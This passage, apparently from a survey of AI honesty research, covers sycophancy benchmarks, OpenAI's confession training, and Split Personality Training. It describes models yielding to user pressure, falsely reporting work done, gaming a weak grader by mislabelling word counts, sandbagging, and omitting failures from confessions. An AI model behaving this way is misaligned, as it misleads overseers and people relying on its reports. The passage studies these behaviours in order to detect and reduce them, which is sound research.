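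Developers still need to train models to resist pressure, because many give in too easily. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a student insisted that correct engineering work was wrong. Commercial models rejected the correct work on 12.4% of the problems they could solve themselves. Gemini 4 Argon did so least often, at 1.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro most often, at 25.5%.

### Confessions

The most developed proposal for reducing the incentive to hide a falsehood is to reward honesty separately from everything else. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model has answered, a further instruction asks for a confession, which lists:

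- what the answer was supposed to do
- whether it did each of those things
- any uncertainties or difficult judgements

Suppose the medical assistant falsely reports that it checked every patient record. Its answer may earn a high reward if the grader doesn't notice. The assistant then earns a separate reward for admitting in its confession that it skipped some records, and the admission does not reduce the reward for the answer.

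In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases. The share of misbehaviour that it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be 8.8% if the model misbehaved in half of the cases, and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them.

OpenAI also tested training with a grader that was easy to fool. The model had to write sentences with exact numbers of words, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to label sentences with the required number even when it was wrong. The same weak grader judged the model's confessions, but the confessions became more honest during training, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its failures.

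Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this by comparing the chances of success. If an honest attempt at a hard task passes 10% of the time and a trick passes 50% of the time, the trick earns more reward. But a model that cheated can easily show how it did so when it confesses. If the grader accepts an honest confession more than half the time and a false one half the time, the honest confession earns more reward, even though the grader is easy to fool.

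This explanation works best for obvious cheating. When a falsehood is subtle, the grader may rarely detect an omission from the confession, and may misinterpret an honest account. If it would catch an omission 1% of the time but wrongly mark down a full confession 5% of the time, the model scores better by admitting something minor and omitting the rest. Giving more reward for more serious admissions could change this, provided the grader can interpret them correctly.

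Training did not improve every kind of confession. In a later run, the model seemed to become less forthcoming about deliberately doing badly on a test, though most of the cases were borderline because it admitted giving wrong answers but not why. A confession may also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. A monitor often did worse when it was shown confessions instead of the model's written reasoning, although some of those tests did not involve wrongdoing. However, confessions worked even when the model wrote no reasoning.

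*Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the report from the answer more completely than confessions and self-report fine-tuning, which change the same parameters that produce the model's ordinary answers. It trains an honest persona in a small set of extra parameters that developers switch on only when they want a report, so this training can't make the ordinary answers worse.

Asking a model to confess in a separate report addresses dishonesty more directly than error. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from real confusion, so an assistant that sincerely believes the fake doctor would probably have nothing to confess. Even when the assistant knows its answer is false, a confession helps the patient only if the hospital requests it before showing the answer and withholds answers the assistant admits are wrong.
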